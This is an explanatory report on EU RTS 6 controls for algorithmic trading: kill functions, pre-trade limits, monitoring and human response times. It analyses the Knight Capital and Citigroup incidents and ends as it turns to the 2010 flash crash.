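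These rules are likely to be renumbered but otherwise change little. The revision of RTS 7 that ESMA sent to the Commission in April 2025 moves the kill function from Article 18 to Article 16 and keeps its wording. In late 2025, Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFIR and MiFID II review* still listed the revision as an ESMA final report, but not among the measures the Commission had decided to delay. The existing RTS 7 applies until the new version takes effect.

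### A router that keeps sending orders

Suppose a router has a parent order to buy 10,000 shares. It has bought 2,000 and has a child order for 500 waiting on each of two exchanges. Its program keeps orders for 1,000 shares in the market until it has bought the full amount. The firm suspects a fault and uses its kill function, and both exchanges confirm the cancellations.

The router's records now show 8,000 shares still to buy and no orders in the market, so it sends two new orders of 500. This sequence is consistent with Article 12, because the firm was able to cancel all its unexecuted orders and did so. The firm can cancel the new orders too, but the router will replace them again. If the router counts its purchases correctly, the cycle ends once it has bought 10,000 shares. Knight's router no longer kept this count, so it would have gone on sending orders indefinitely.

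Cancelling every new order as it arrives would not solve the problem, because an order whose price allows an immediate match executes on arrival and leaves nothing to cancel. With a fast router and plenty of sellers, the firm could cancel continuously and still buy most of the shares.

RTS 6 still covers the router, because ESMA treats software that automatically moves the remaining part of an order between venues, cancelling and replacing it each time, as algorithmic trading. The firm must therefore be able to shut the router down under Article 14, and can ask each exchange to suspend its access in the meantime. After that, one mass cancellation is enough.

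A supervisor might still say that a kill function is not "effective" if it lets the router refill the book. ESMA used that word when it called the function essential for cases in which an algorithm misbehaves. This would be a fair criticism of the firm's design, but as a legal argument it has more support in Article 14(3), which is about shutting the system down, than in Article 12. A firm that tests only whether its orders disappear will pass with this router, so it also needs to watch for new orders afterwards.

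### A hedge with one side missing

In the second case, the algorithm stops completely and this leaves the firm worse off. The firm has bought 50,000 shares at €10 each. To protect it against a fall in the price, its algorithm is selling futures, which are contracts to deliver the same shares later at a price fixed now. The algorithm has sold futures on 10,000 shares, and its order to sell futures on the other 40,000 is still open on another exchange. An alert sounds, and the firm shuts down the algorithm and cancels all its open orders.

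The kill function cancelled the firm's remaining hedge order but left its share position open, so the firm now owns 50,000 shares and has hedged only 10,000 of them. If the price falls by 30 cents, it loses €15,000 on the shares and gains €3,000 on the futures, a net loss of €12,000. A complete hedge would have offset the full loss on the shares.

A selective cancellation could have left the futures order in place, but the labels that Article 12 requires might not have helped the firm find it. They identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Here the same algorithm was buying the shares and selling the futures, so both sides of the trade would carry the same label. To keep the hedge, the firm would need a record of which orders protect which positions, which Article 12 does not require.

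Keeping the futures order may not be safe either, because if the fault was in the algorithm's pricing, that order may be wrong too. The firm then has to choose between a doubtful order and an exposure of €400,000. It should know the size of the exposure, because Article 17 requires it to be able to calculate this in real time. Article 14 also requires it to have another way to manage the position, perhaps a trader who can sell the remaining futures by hand. Selling the 40,000 shares quickly would also end the exposure, but could push down the price the firm receives. RTS 6 leaves the firm to decide whether to hedge, sell or hold.

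## Automatic limits that act before any person does

A kill function does nothing until someone decides to use it, so Article 15 of RTS 6 also requires firms to check every order automatically before it reaches a trading venue. An automatic check can reject an order for 50,000 shares before anyone has noticed it or worked out why it is so large.

RTS 6 requires firms to block orders of "uncommonly large" value or size, but the European Commission let each firm set its own limits because a normal order for a large bank may be far too large for a small trading firm. A firm can therefore have every required control and still set its limits so high that they block very few orders.

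### What each control checks

Take the firm from the earlier example, which is buying 10,000 shares at about €10 in child orders of 500. Suppose it has set the following limits:

| Control | Limit | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price, €10.00 | Buy at €10.02 | Buy at €100.20, after a slip with the decimal point |
| Maximum order value | €120,000 | 500 shares at €10.02 (€5,010) | 15,000 shares at €10 (€150,000) |
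| Maximum order volume | 20,000 shares | 500 shares | 50,000 shares in another company at €0.50 |
| Message limit | 100 messages a second to one order book | 20 child orders over an hour | The 101st message within a second |
| Execution throttle | 200 repeated executions | 20 child orders, filled in 60 executions | Anything after the 200th execution |
| Market risk limit | €150,000 in any one share | A first purchase of €100,000 | A new €20,000 order on top of €100,000 in shares and €40,000 in open orders |
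| Credit risk limit | €50,000 for one client | A €10,000 order from a client who owes nothing | The same order from a client who already owes €45,000 |

Firms need separate limits on the value and volume of an order because each catches errors that the other misses. An order for 15,000 shares may be under the volume limit but over the value limit. An order for 50,000 shares at €0.50 each costs only €25,000, but the volume limit can still block it in case somebody typed an extra zero.

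Price collars have to work both order by order and over a period of time. Suppose a faulty algorithm buys at €10.40, then at €10.80, then at €11.20, and each purchase moves the last traded price up to that level. Every order is within 5 percent of the last traded price, so a collar set at 5 percent stops none of them. A second collar, set at 10 percent above the price ten minutes earlier, blocks the order at €11.20.

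The message limit catches a fault that the price and size checks miss. An algorithm that switches an order's price between €10.01 and €10.02 hundreds of times a second may never trade, but it can flood the venue's systems.

When one of these checks rejects an order, the algorithm that sent it keeps running and can send another. The execution throttle instead disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Article 15(3) is loosely worded: it refers first to the number of times a firm has applied a strategy and then to "repeated executions", which could mean trades. A busy router would reach any fixed number of trades on a normal day, so the firm has to count them for each strategy or parent order. At Knight, a throttle of 200 per parent order would have disabled the router when the first of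 the 212 orders reached that number.

Market risk is the danger of losing money when prices move, and credit risk is the danger that a client or trading partner fails to pay. A firm must base its limits for both on factors that include its capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk, and adjust them as prices and liquidity change. It must automatically block or cancel orders that could take it past its risk thresholds. Open orders should count towards these limits, as they do in the table, because all of them might execute. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but the SEC found that these limits did not include open orders.

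### Limits for a new algorithm

Article 8 also requires a firm to set limits, before it deploys an algorithm, on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of venues it uses. The firm in the example might start a new algorithm on one exchange, in three shares, with orders of up to 100 shares and a maximum position of €5,000. If the algorithm then buys without stopping, the firm ends up with no more than €5,000 of unwanted shares.

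The recitals call for "cautious" limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has worked well on another venue. Neither the recitals nor Article 8 specifies when a firm may relax the limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money, found that firms introduced algorithms slowly and in phases. Some sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely before going further.

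Knight also installed its new code in stages, but this did not limit how much the servers could trade on 1 August. The faulty algorithm was the old one, so a deployment limit would have helped only if Knight had applied it to everything the router sent, not just to orders from the new code.

### Large orders and loops

A size limit applied only to child orders can easily miss a typing error. If a trader enters 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, the execution algorithm splits the parent order into 200 child orders of 500 shares, and every one of them passes. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their value and volume limits to the parent order as well. A 20,000-share limit would then block the mistaken order before the algorithm could split it.

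Knight's orders would have passed both tests, because its parent and child orders were small. ESMA expects a further check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent order, to catch loops in the executing algorithm. Power Peg's counter did much the same job before it was disabled. The check has to be independent of the algorithm, or the fault that causes the loop can disable the check too. It also has to count executed shares plus open orders, and leave out cancelled ones. Otherwise an algorithm that often cancels and replaces its orders will trip the check while working normally.

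### Knight's $2 million limit

If Knight had connected the 33 Account's $2 million gross limit to order entry, the limit would have stopped the router almost at once. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.46 million a second, so they would have reached the limit in about 0.8 seconds. This assumes that the positions grew steadily, that they all went into the 33 Account, and that the account started empty. It also assumes that the limit covered long and short positions added together, which is the usual meaning of "gross".

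The first assumption is doubtful, since trading volume suggests the failure began slowly. But even if the positions had grown at a hundredth of the average rate, Knight would have reached the limit in 81 seconds.

Knight may not have been able to run its business with such a limit. The account also held other positions, and the SEC's order does not give the account's usual size. If it regularly came close to $2 million, a connected limit would have repeatedly held up genuine customer orders. The firm-wide threshold that the SEC found missing would have been much higher. The table applies the same average rate to higher limits. It also assumes that Knight would have lost the same 7 cents per dollar of position that it actually lost, which probably overstates the losses because smaller positions are easier to sell.

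| Limit that blocks new orders | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes (actual) | More than $460 million (actual) |

Even a limit 250 times higher than the one on the account would have prevented most of the loss. But it would have had to use figures from the orders themselves, because Knight's position monitor fell behind when trading was heavy.

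### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block is a limit that the trader cannot override, whereas a soft block is a warning that the trader can override. According to ESMA's briefing, firms must have hard blocks to comply with Article 15, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended.

Under ESMA's test, a control is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can release the blocked order, whatever the firm calls the control. Traders must not get round a hard block by changing the limit or splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. Even with a third party's consent, someone must first review the limit thoroughly, and any change to it should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limits into the algorithm's code.

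Soft blocks should have lower thresholds, so that the warning comes before the order reaches the hard limit. ESMA recommends making the trader re-enter the order details, for example, to dismiss a warning. Several warnings in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

An automatic limit can sometimes block a legitimate trade. If a client of the firm in the example intends to buy 15,000 shares at €10, the €120,000 limit stops the order. Article 15(6) allows the firm to submit it anyway, but only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. The €120,000 limit still applies to the next order.

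### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The order went through both the firm's hard blocks and its soft blocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the incident, as does the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms.

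Citigroup had bought futures on a world share index from a client, which exposed it to a fall in share prices. A trader wanted to offset part of this exposure by selling a basket of the European shares in the index. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order management system. The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each of which was worth about $7,684.

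The trader then checked the basket's value in another field. This field depended on an external price feed, which was down, so the system substituted a price of −1. It multiplied that by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A final confirmation window showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

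| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm spread the orders over the day instead of sending them all at once. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's exposure was wrong and cancelled the basket at 9:10 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the amount intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

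The hard blocks worked as designed, stopping any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single company. But the $444 billion basket was spread over 349 companies, an average of $1.27 billion each, so most of the orders were under the limit. The hard blocks removed more than half the basket by value, but the rest was still over 3,000 times larger than the basket the trader wanted. The average order in that intended basket would have been about $166,000, or one twelve-thousandth of the $2 billion limit.

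A hard block on total basket value would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but in London the firm had only a soft block on baskets above $100 million. Because the price feed was missing, the trader saw a warning that the system could not find the basket's value, and could still continue. The missing feed therefore weakened both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up. A safer design would refuse any basket whose value it cannot calculate.

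The soft blocks, by contrast, failed because they depended on the trader doubting the order, and the trader believed it was correct. A hard block doesn't depend on what the trader believes. Requiring the trader to re-enter the order, as ESMA recommends, might not have helped if the trader had typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. Asking for the total value in dollars would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

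Another limit, which suspended sales of a share when its price had moved too far since the order arrived, had become too loose. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it for the next two years. On 2 May the limit suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5 percent threshold would have stopped more.

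Within two weeks, Citigroup had returned that threshold to 5 percent, cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it is 69 times the size of the intended trade. If a trader types one zero too many and enters $580 million, the only control that would apply is a soft block on the basket's total.

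The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, in each case after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses going back to 2018 that it had repeatedly warned the firm about. BaFin, the German regulator, separately fined Citigroup's German company €12.975 million, according to the regulator's notice *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reported that the company had outsourced the monitoring and management system for its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it.

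### What a tight limit costs

Citigroup could have avoided the incident with much lower limits, but those would also have blocked some genuine trades. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 orders a firm sends each day are legitimately for more than 5,000 shares. A hard limit of 5,000 shares would block all 20 unless each got an exceptional override. A limit of 10,000 might block none of them, but it would double the size of the largest mistaken order that could get through.

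Blocking only one half of a linked trade can do more harm than letting both halves through. The PRA describes a case from May 2018 in which Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares in the same company at the same closing price, to transfer a client's position. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no limit on the price, in time for the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit was sensible, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders, so the staff did not know they belonged together.

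A false stop removes a market maker's quotes from the market. ESMA expects firms to apply pre-trade controls to market makers' quotes as they would to any other order, but market makers must also meet their quoting agreements with venues. A narrow price collar is most likely to trip when prices are moving fast, which is also when other traders most need quotes. Citigroup's decision to widen its threshold in March 2020 was therefore reasonable at the time.

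The checks also slow orders down. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the credit and capital checks that the American market access rule required from November 2011. The delay drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, but trading became cheaper for everyone else. Firms that quote prices lose money when a faster trader reaches an outdated quote before they can change it, and the delay gave them more time to update. The study is good evidence that mandatory checks need not harm a market, but it measured only the effect of delay, not how many legitimate orders the checks rejected.

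### How firms set their limits

In *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers*, Manninen, Pesonen and Åkerfeldt (2024) asked Finnish firms how they set their limits. One firm drew on experience to set its maximum order value as low as it could without unnecessarily restricting daily trading. An asset manager derived its limits from those its clients had set. Another firm based its message limit on the number of messages that would suggest a software error, and one had its algorithms slow down automatically when they reached a certain number of messages.

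ESMA wants firms to document their method and support it with data. They should at least record how often each limit trips, and use the figures when they revise it. A limit that trips every day is probably too tight, and people will get used to overriding it. A limit that never trips is harder to interpret, because it may be too loose or there may not have been an error for it to catch yet. ESMA also expects firms to test their controls before deployment, after major changes to the code behind them, and after incidents or market changes that cast doubt on them.

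The briefing also covers AI-generated trading signals, which earlier guidance on calibration could largely leave out. Some firms now use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce signals that conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. When these firms set their limits, ESMA expects them to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, whether or not the underlying technology is deterministic (always gives the same output for the same input).

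Suppose a simple rule can send the execution algorithm a signal for at most 5,000 shares. The firm can set a limit just above that. A neural network that never exceeded 5,000 shares in testing could still signal for 80,000 in a market unlike any in its training or tests. The firm can't derive a limit from the model's past behaviour alone, so it has to start from the loss it can bear. The pre-trade control works the same way in both cases because it checks the order regardless of how it was generated.

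### What supervisors found

In January 2024, ESMA launched the review behind the briefing, after sending questionnaires to a sample of firms (ESMA, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported that when the review ended in mid-2025, most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

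In the Finnish part of the review, every firm said it had the required controls, but some had no price control of their own and relied on their broker's or the venue's. Manninen and colleagues doubted that these firms had fully considered what would happen if someone typed a wrong price limit into an algorithm. In its briefing, ESMA now tells firms not to rely solely on the venue's controls.

Only some of the Finnish firms used execution throttles. The firms described throttles as relevant mainly to high-frequency trading, which none of them did. ESMA accepts that a firm may leave out a control that doesn't fit its business, if it justifies this in its annual self-assessment. But Knight's loop occurred in a router that was filling small customer orders, so an execution algorithm can need a throttle too.

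All the firms in the Finnish sample said that a trader could bypass a hard block only if another person at the firm took part. Under ESMA's later guidance, a colleague's agreement would not be enough without a review of the limit. At some firms the compliance function had no apparent role in the controls, and at one of them risk management had none either. The sample was small and its firms varied widely, so it is weak evidence of how common these gaps are across the EU.

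The FCA's 2025 review was more favourable. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server that every order had to pass through before leaving the firm, where Knight had no adequate check. But the FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and did not report testing the controls with faulty orders. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls. The FCA asked two of the ten for attestations, or formal assurances that they would make the required improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

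## Real-time monitoring and the decision to stop

Some faults get past automatic limits, as most of Citigroup's mistaken orders did in 2022. The trader who had entered those orders finally cancelled them. For such cases, RTS 6 requires people to watch trading algorithms as they run and to step in when something goes wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats monitoring and intervention as the two parts of overseeing a running system.

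*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. RTS 6 uses all three. Someone must authorise each blocked order that the firm still wants to send, traders and risk staff monitor trading in real time, and senior managers approve a yearly assessment of the whole system. But most orders go out without individual approval, so the firm relies on traders and risk staff to notice a fault.

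### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the European Commission's rules requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code in real time, including its clients' trading, during the hours when it sends orders to venues. Staff must look for signs of disorderly trading, including across markets or products if the firm trades in more than one.

The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function. The trader knows best what the algorithm should be doing but may be the slowest to admit that it has gone wrong. A third party may do the independent monitoring if it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions.

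The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of "the relevant event". RTS 6 does not define this event, which can come well after the fault. Suppose a firm sets an alert for when a position passes $100 million. If it grew at Knight's average rate, the position would take 41 seconds to reach that size, so the alert could arrive 46 seconds after the fault began and still be on time. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

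After an alert, the firm must act "as soon as possible", if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Recital 12 softens this by allowing for a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. RTS 6 therefore sets a time limit for the computer to raise an alert but not for staff to respond to it. According to ESMA's 2026 briefing, the response can range from stopping one algorithm in one share to using the kill function. ESMA expects firms to write down in advance what staff should do when, for example, an execution throttle trips or a trader triggers several blocks in a row.

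Regulators, trading venues and clearing houses must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including out-of-hours procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes, but contacting a firm helps only if the message reaches someone who can stop the system.

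RTS 6 is less strict about monitoring the firm's own exposure. Article 17 requires "continuous" assessment of market and credit risk, but in *“Continuous” assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017), ESMA told firms that this assessment does not have to run in real time. Yet staff noticed both faults by looking at exposure. Senior staff at Knight saw positions building up, and Citigroup's trader saw the wrong figure in a risk system. Firms must already be able to calculate their exposure in real time, so it would make sense to attach an alert to it.

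### Who can order a stop

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have either direct access to the kill function or contact at all times with the people who do. Under Article 3, risk and compliance staff must know enough about algorithmic trading to follow up on automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge the traders when an algorithm causes disorder. The firm must also employ enough skilled people to manage its systems, and it must keep their training up to date and regularly evaluate their skills.

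ESMA gives two examples of who does not qualify as an independent monitor. The head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader independently. At Knight, mainly the technology team handled the emergency. At Citigroup, the desk that normally monitored orders from the firm's own traders belonged to the technology division, so under ESMA's guidance it could not have been the independent monitor either. Citigroup had set up a separate team for independent monitoring in 2018.

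Article 3 guarantees a risk officer the authority to challenge a trader, which is weaker than the authority to overrule one. If the officer asks a trader to stop an algorithm and the trader refuses, the officer has used that authority and the algorithm is still running. The firm's policy for using the kill function therefore has to specify whose decision prevails. A sensible policy would let either of them stop the algorithm alone but require both to agree before it restarts.

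### How long a human stop takes

A delay budget divides the time between a fault and a completed stop into stages. The table compares two invented cases with the Citigroup incident, whose timings come from the FCA's notice. For simplicity, the fault itself sets off the alert in the invented cases.

| Stage | Prepared staff (assumed) | Unprepared staff (assumed) | Citigroup, 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
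| Event to alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Up to 6 seconds |
| Alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Recognition to decision | 30 seconds | 6 minutes 25 seconds | About 3½ minutes, including cancellation |
| Decision to cancellation | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Included above |
| **Total** | **1 minute** | **10 minutes** | **13 minutes 50 seconds** |

Citigroup's computers generated 284 alerts between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, one for each order above $25 million. But the team that usually watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it normally monitored clients' orders. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the fall in the market. It called other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

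According to the PRA, the trader found the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. The independent monitoring team sent its first e-mail about the incident at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

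Knight's average rates show what such delays could cost with a faster fault:

| Time until the stop | Executions | Unwanted position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 13 minutes 50 seconds | 1.2 million | $2.0 billion | $141 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | More than $460 million |

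As with the earlier loss estimates, the figures for the shorter times are probably too high. Even so, a firm trading at this rate could build up a $12 million position before the law requires an alert, and no human monitor can prevent that. A person who stops the system after one minute can still avoid about 98 percent of the eventual loss, and one who stops it after ten minutes can avoid about 78 percent.

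A firm can also work backwards from the loss it can afford to how fast a position may grow. Suppose that loss is $1 million and its staff need one minute to stop a system. At Knight's loss of about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted position, the position must not exceed roughly $14.5 million after a minute. It can therefore grow by about $240,000 a second, a tenth of Knight's average rate. If the firm's automatic limits allow faster growth, its staff cannot keep the loss within $1 million, however well they do their job.

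People are more useful against faults that build up slowly or that nobody thought to set a limit for. They can also consider factors that a limit does not include, such as whether an order protects another position.

### How people respond to alarms

Research on self-driving cars gives an idea of how fast people can respond in fairly simple conditions. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed studies that measured how long drivers took to first deliberately steer or brake after the car asked them to take over. An analysis of 520 cases put the average at 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times were typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average.

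A driver hears one alarm and usually has to steer or brake, while a trader may face hundreds of alerts and has to work out which system they concern, whether the trading is wrong and what to stop. The driving figures are therefore closer to a minimum for recognising a trading fault than to a realistic estimate.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in conditions closer to those at a trading desk. In it, 92 people, mostly engineering students, dealt with faults in a simulated chemical plant. One group's system filtered out non-critical alarms. When a fault set off a flood of alarms, this group made fewer errors than a group that received every alarm, but it did not take manual control significantly faster. In the two scenarios without a flood, the filter made little difference.

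Citigroup's 284 alerts were a flood of this kind. Its monitoring screen showed that they all came from one desk and one trader, but a single alert for a $189 billion basket would have been harder to miss. Filtering can also hide a fault. The independent team's system removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, which covered most of the value at stake. Grouping related alerts and ranking them by size would have been safer than discarding them. Citigroup had identified the need for ranking after its failed share transfer in 2018.

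False alarms make people less responsive over time. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing a familiar alarm without checking the patient. These are nurses' own accounts, but *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites an American observational study in which nurses exposed to more alarms that needed no action responded more slowly.

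It is less clear how far making a firm's alarms more accurate would solve this. In one of the experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier studies found that drivers complied less when false alarms were more frequent, while others found little difference.

Staff may also show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

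Professional traders may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found it under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. Five of the nine had used paid online participants with little stake in the result. But Citigroup's trader was a professional doing a real task and still trusted one wrong figure on the screen.

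Experience may not help much with rare failures, because someone who watches an algorithm work correctly for two years gets almost no practice at stopping it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the "irony of automation", in which a person finds it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable.

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

A trader may hesitate to stop a system that makes money, because the profit lost to an unnecessary stop is easier to see than the loss avoided by a necessary one. Knight and Citigroup are not good evidence of this reluctance, since both faults were losing money and Citigroup's trader began cancelling the basket as soon as the mistake was clear. A faulty algorithm that shows a profit would be a harder test for the trader, who would have a reason to dismiss the alert. The labelling experiment offers some indirect support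 for this worry, since people corrected less when they liked the technology or when correction took effort.

When losses grow quickly, it is usually better to stop the system before looking for the cause than to look for the cause first, as Knight's staff did. Suppose that pausing a healthy system costs $50,000 in lost business, and that leaving a faulty one running for another minute costs $10.2 million, Knight's average rate of loss. Pausing is then cheaper on average if the chance of a fault is more than about 1 in 200, and staff can suspect a fault that strongly without knowing its cause.

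This calculation leaves out the harm that a sudden withdrawal can do to other traders, which may be serious if the firm is a large market maker. The firm should weigh that harm in advance and give its staff a simple rule, such as stopping the router if it has bought more shares than customers ordered and nobody can explain why within 30 seconds.

### Do the yearly tests show that the stop works?

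RTS 6 requires several tests that bear on a human stop:

| Duty | What the firm tests or reviews | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, stress test | Whether systems and controls withstand twice the six-month peak in messages and in trading volume | Every year |
| Article 14(4), continuity test | The plans for emergencies, including the policy for using the kill function | Every year |
| Article 16(4), contact test | Whether people with authority can reach each other in time | Periodically |
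| Article 9, self-assessment | Systems, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance | Every year |

The stress test covers the firm's monitoring and alerts as well as its kill function. This matters because a monitor can fail just when staff need it, as Knight's did. A demanding enough test could have exposed that weakness.

But testing at twice the past peak may not be demanding enough. Article 10 refers to the highest number of messages in the previous six months without specifying whether that means per second or per day. If a firm handled 10 million messages on its busiest day and spreads 20 million evenly over an 8.5-hour test, its systems handle only about 650 a second. An algorithm stuck in a loop might send 5,000 in one second. ESMA also accepts that doubling the volume of trades is harder to simulate than doubling the messages, and asks only for a "reasonable level of assurance"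 that the systems can cope.

The risk management function brings the results together in a self-assessment report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and explain whether it complies with each, so the kill function needs its own entry. But a firm can truthfully report that it has a kill function, alerts and trained staff without knowing how long it would take to stop a faulty algorithm.

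A firm could test its computers under load with nobody making decisions, rehearse its emergency plan when trading is quiet, and still not know whether its staff can act on an alert under load. Article 10 covers "procedures" as well as controls, which arguably includes the procedure for acting on an alert, but both tests it prescribes are of volume. Citigroup's testing of algorithms had a similar gap. The PRA found that the bank tested each system by itself and did not follow trades from one system to the next.

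A better drill would start a fault in a test environment running at peak load and follow it until trading stops. Staff on duty should not know when it is coming, and some drills should run when the usual team is away, as it was at Citigroup. The firm should record when the alert appeared, when someone understood it, when someone decided to stop, and when the venues confirmed the last cancellation. Some alerts should be harmless, so the firm also learns how often its staff stop a healthy system.

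An average response time can hide the slow responses, which matter most. If 18 drills take 40 seconds each and two take ten minutes, the average is 96 seconds. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $102 million during each ten-minute response, so it should set its automatic limits by the slowest times. It should also continue the drill after the cancellations to check whether the algorithm sends new orders and how long staff take to work out the firm's remaining position.

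## Halting a whole market: the flash crash, circuit breakers and AI traders

A well-drilled firm can stop its own trading systems within a minute. On 6 May 2010, many American firms stopped theirs for sound reasons, and together they left parts of the market with almost no buyers. Share and futures prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes, with some shares selling for a cent, and recovered almost as quickly.

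A kill function cannot prevent a collapse like the flash crash, because using it removes another firm's orders from the market. Trading venues instead use circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone at once. Central bankers now worry that AI trading agents could all react to a shock in the same way.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff of the CFTC and the SEC reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades on CME Group's Chicago exchange. The regulators did not name the seller, but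 it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

The fund manager used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm tried to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule is reasonable as long as high volume means plenty of willing buyers. The algorithm sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, an average of about 3,750 a minute. In an earlier sale, the firm had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000, or fewer than 250 a minute.

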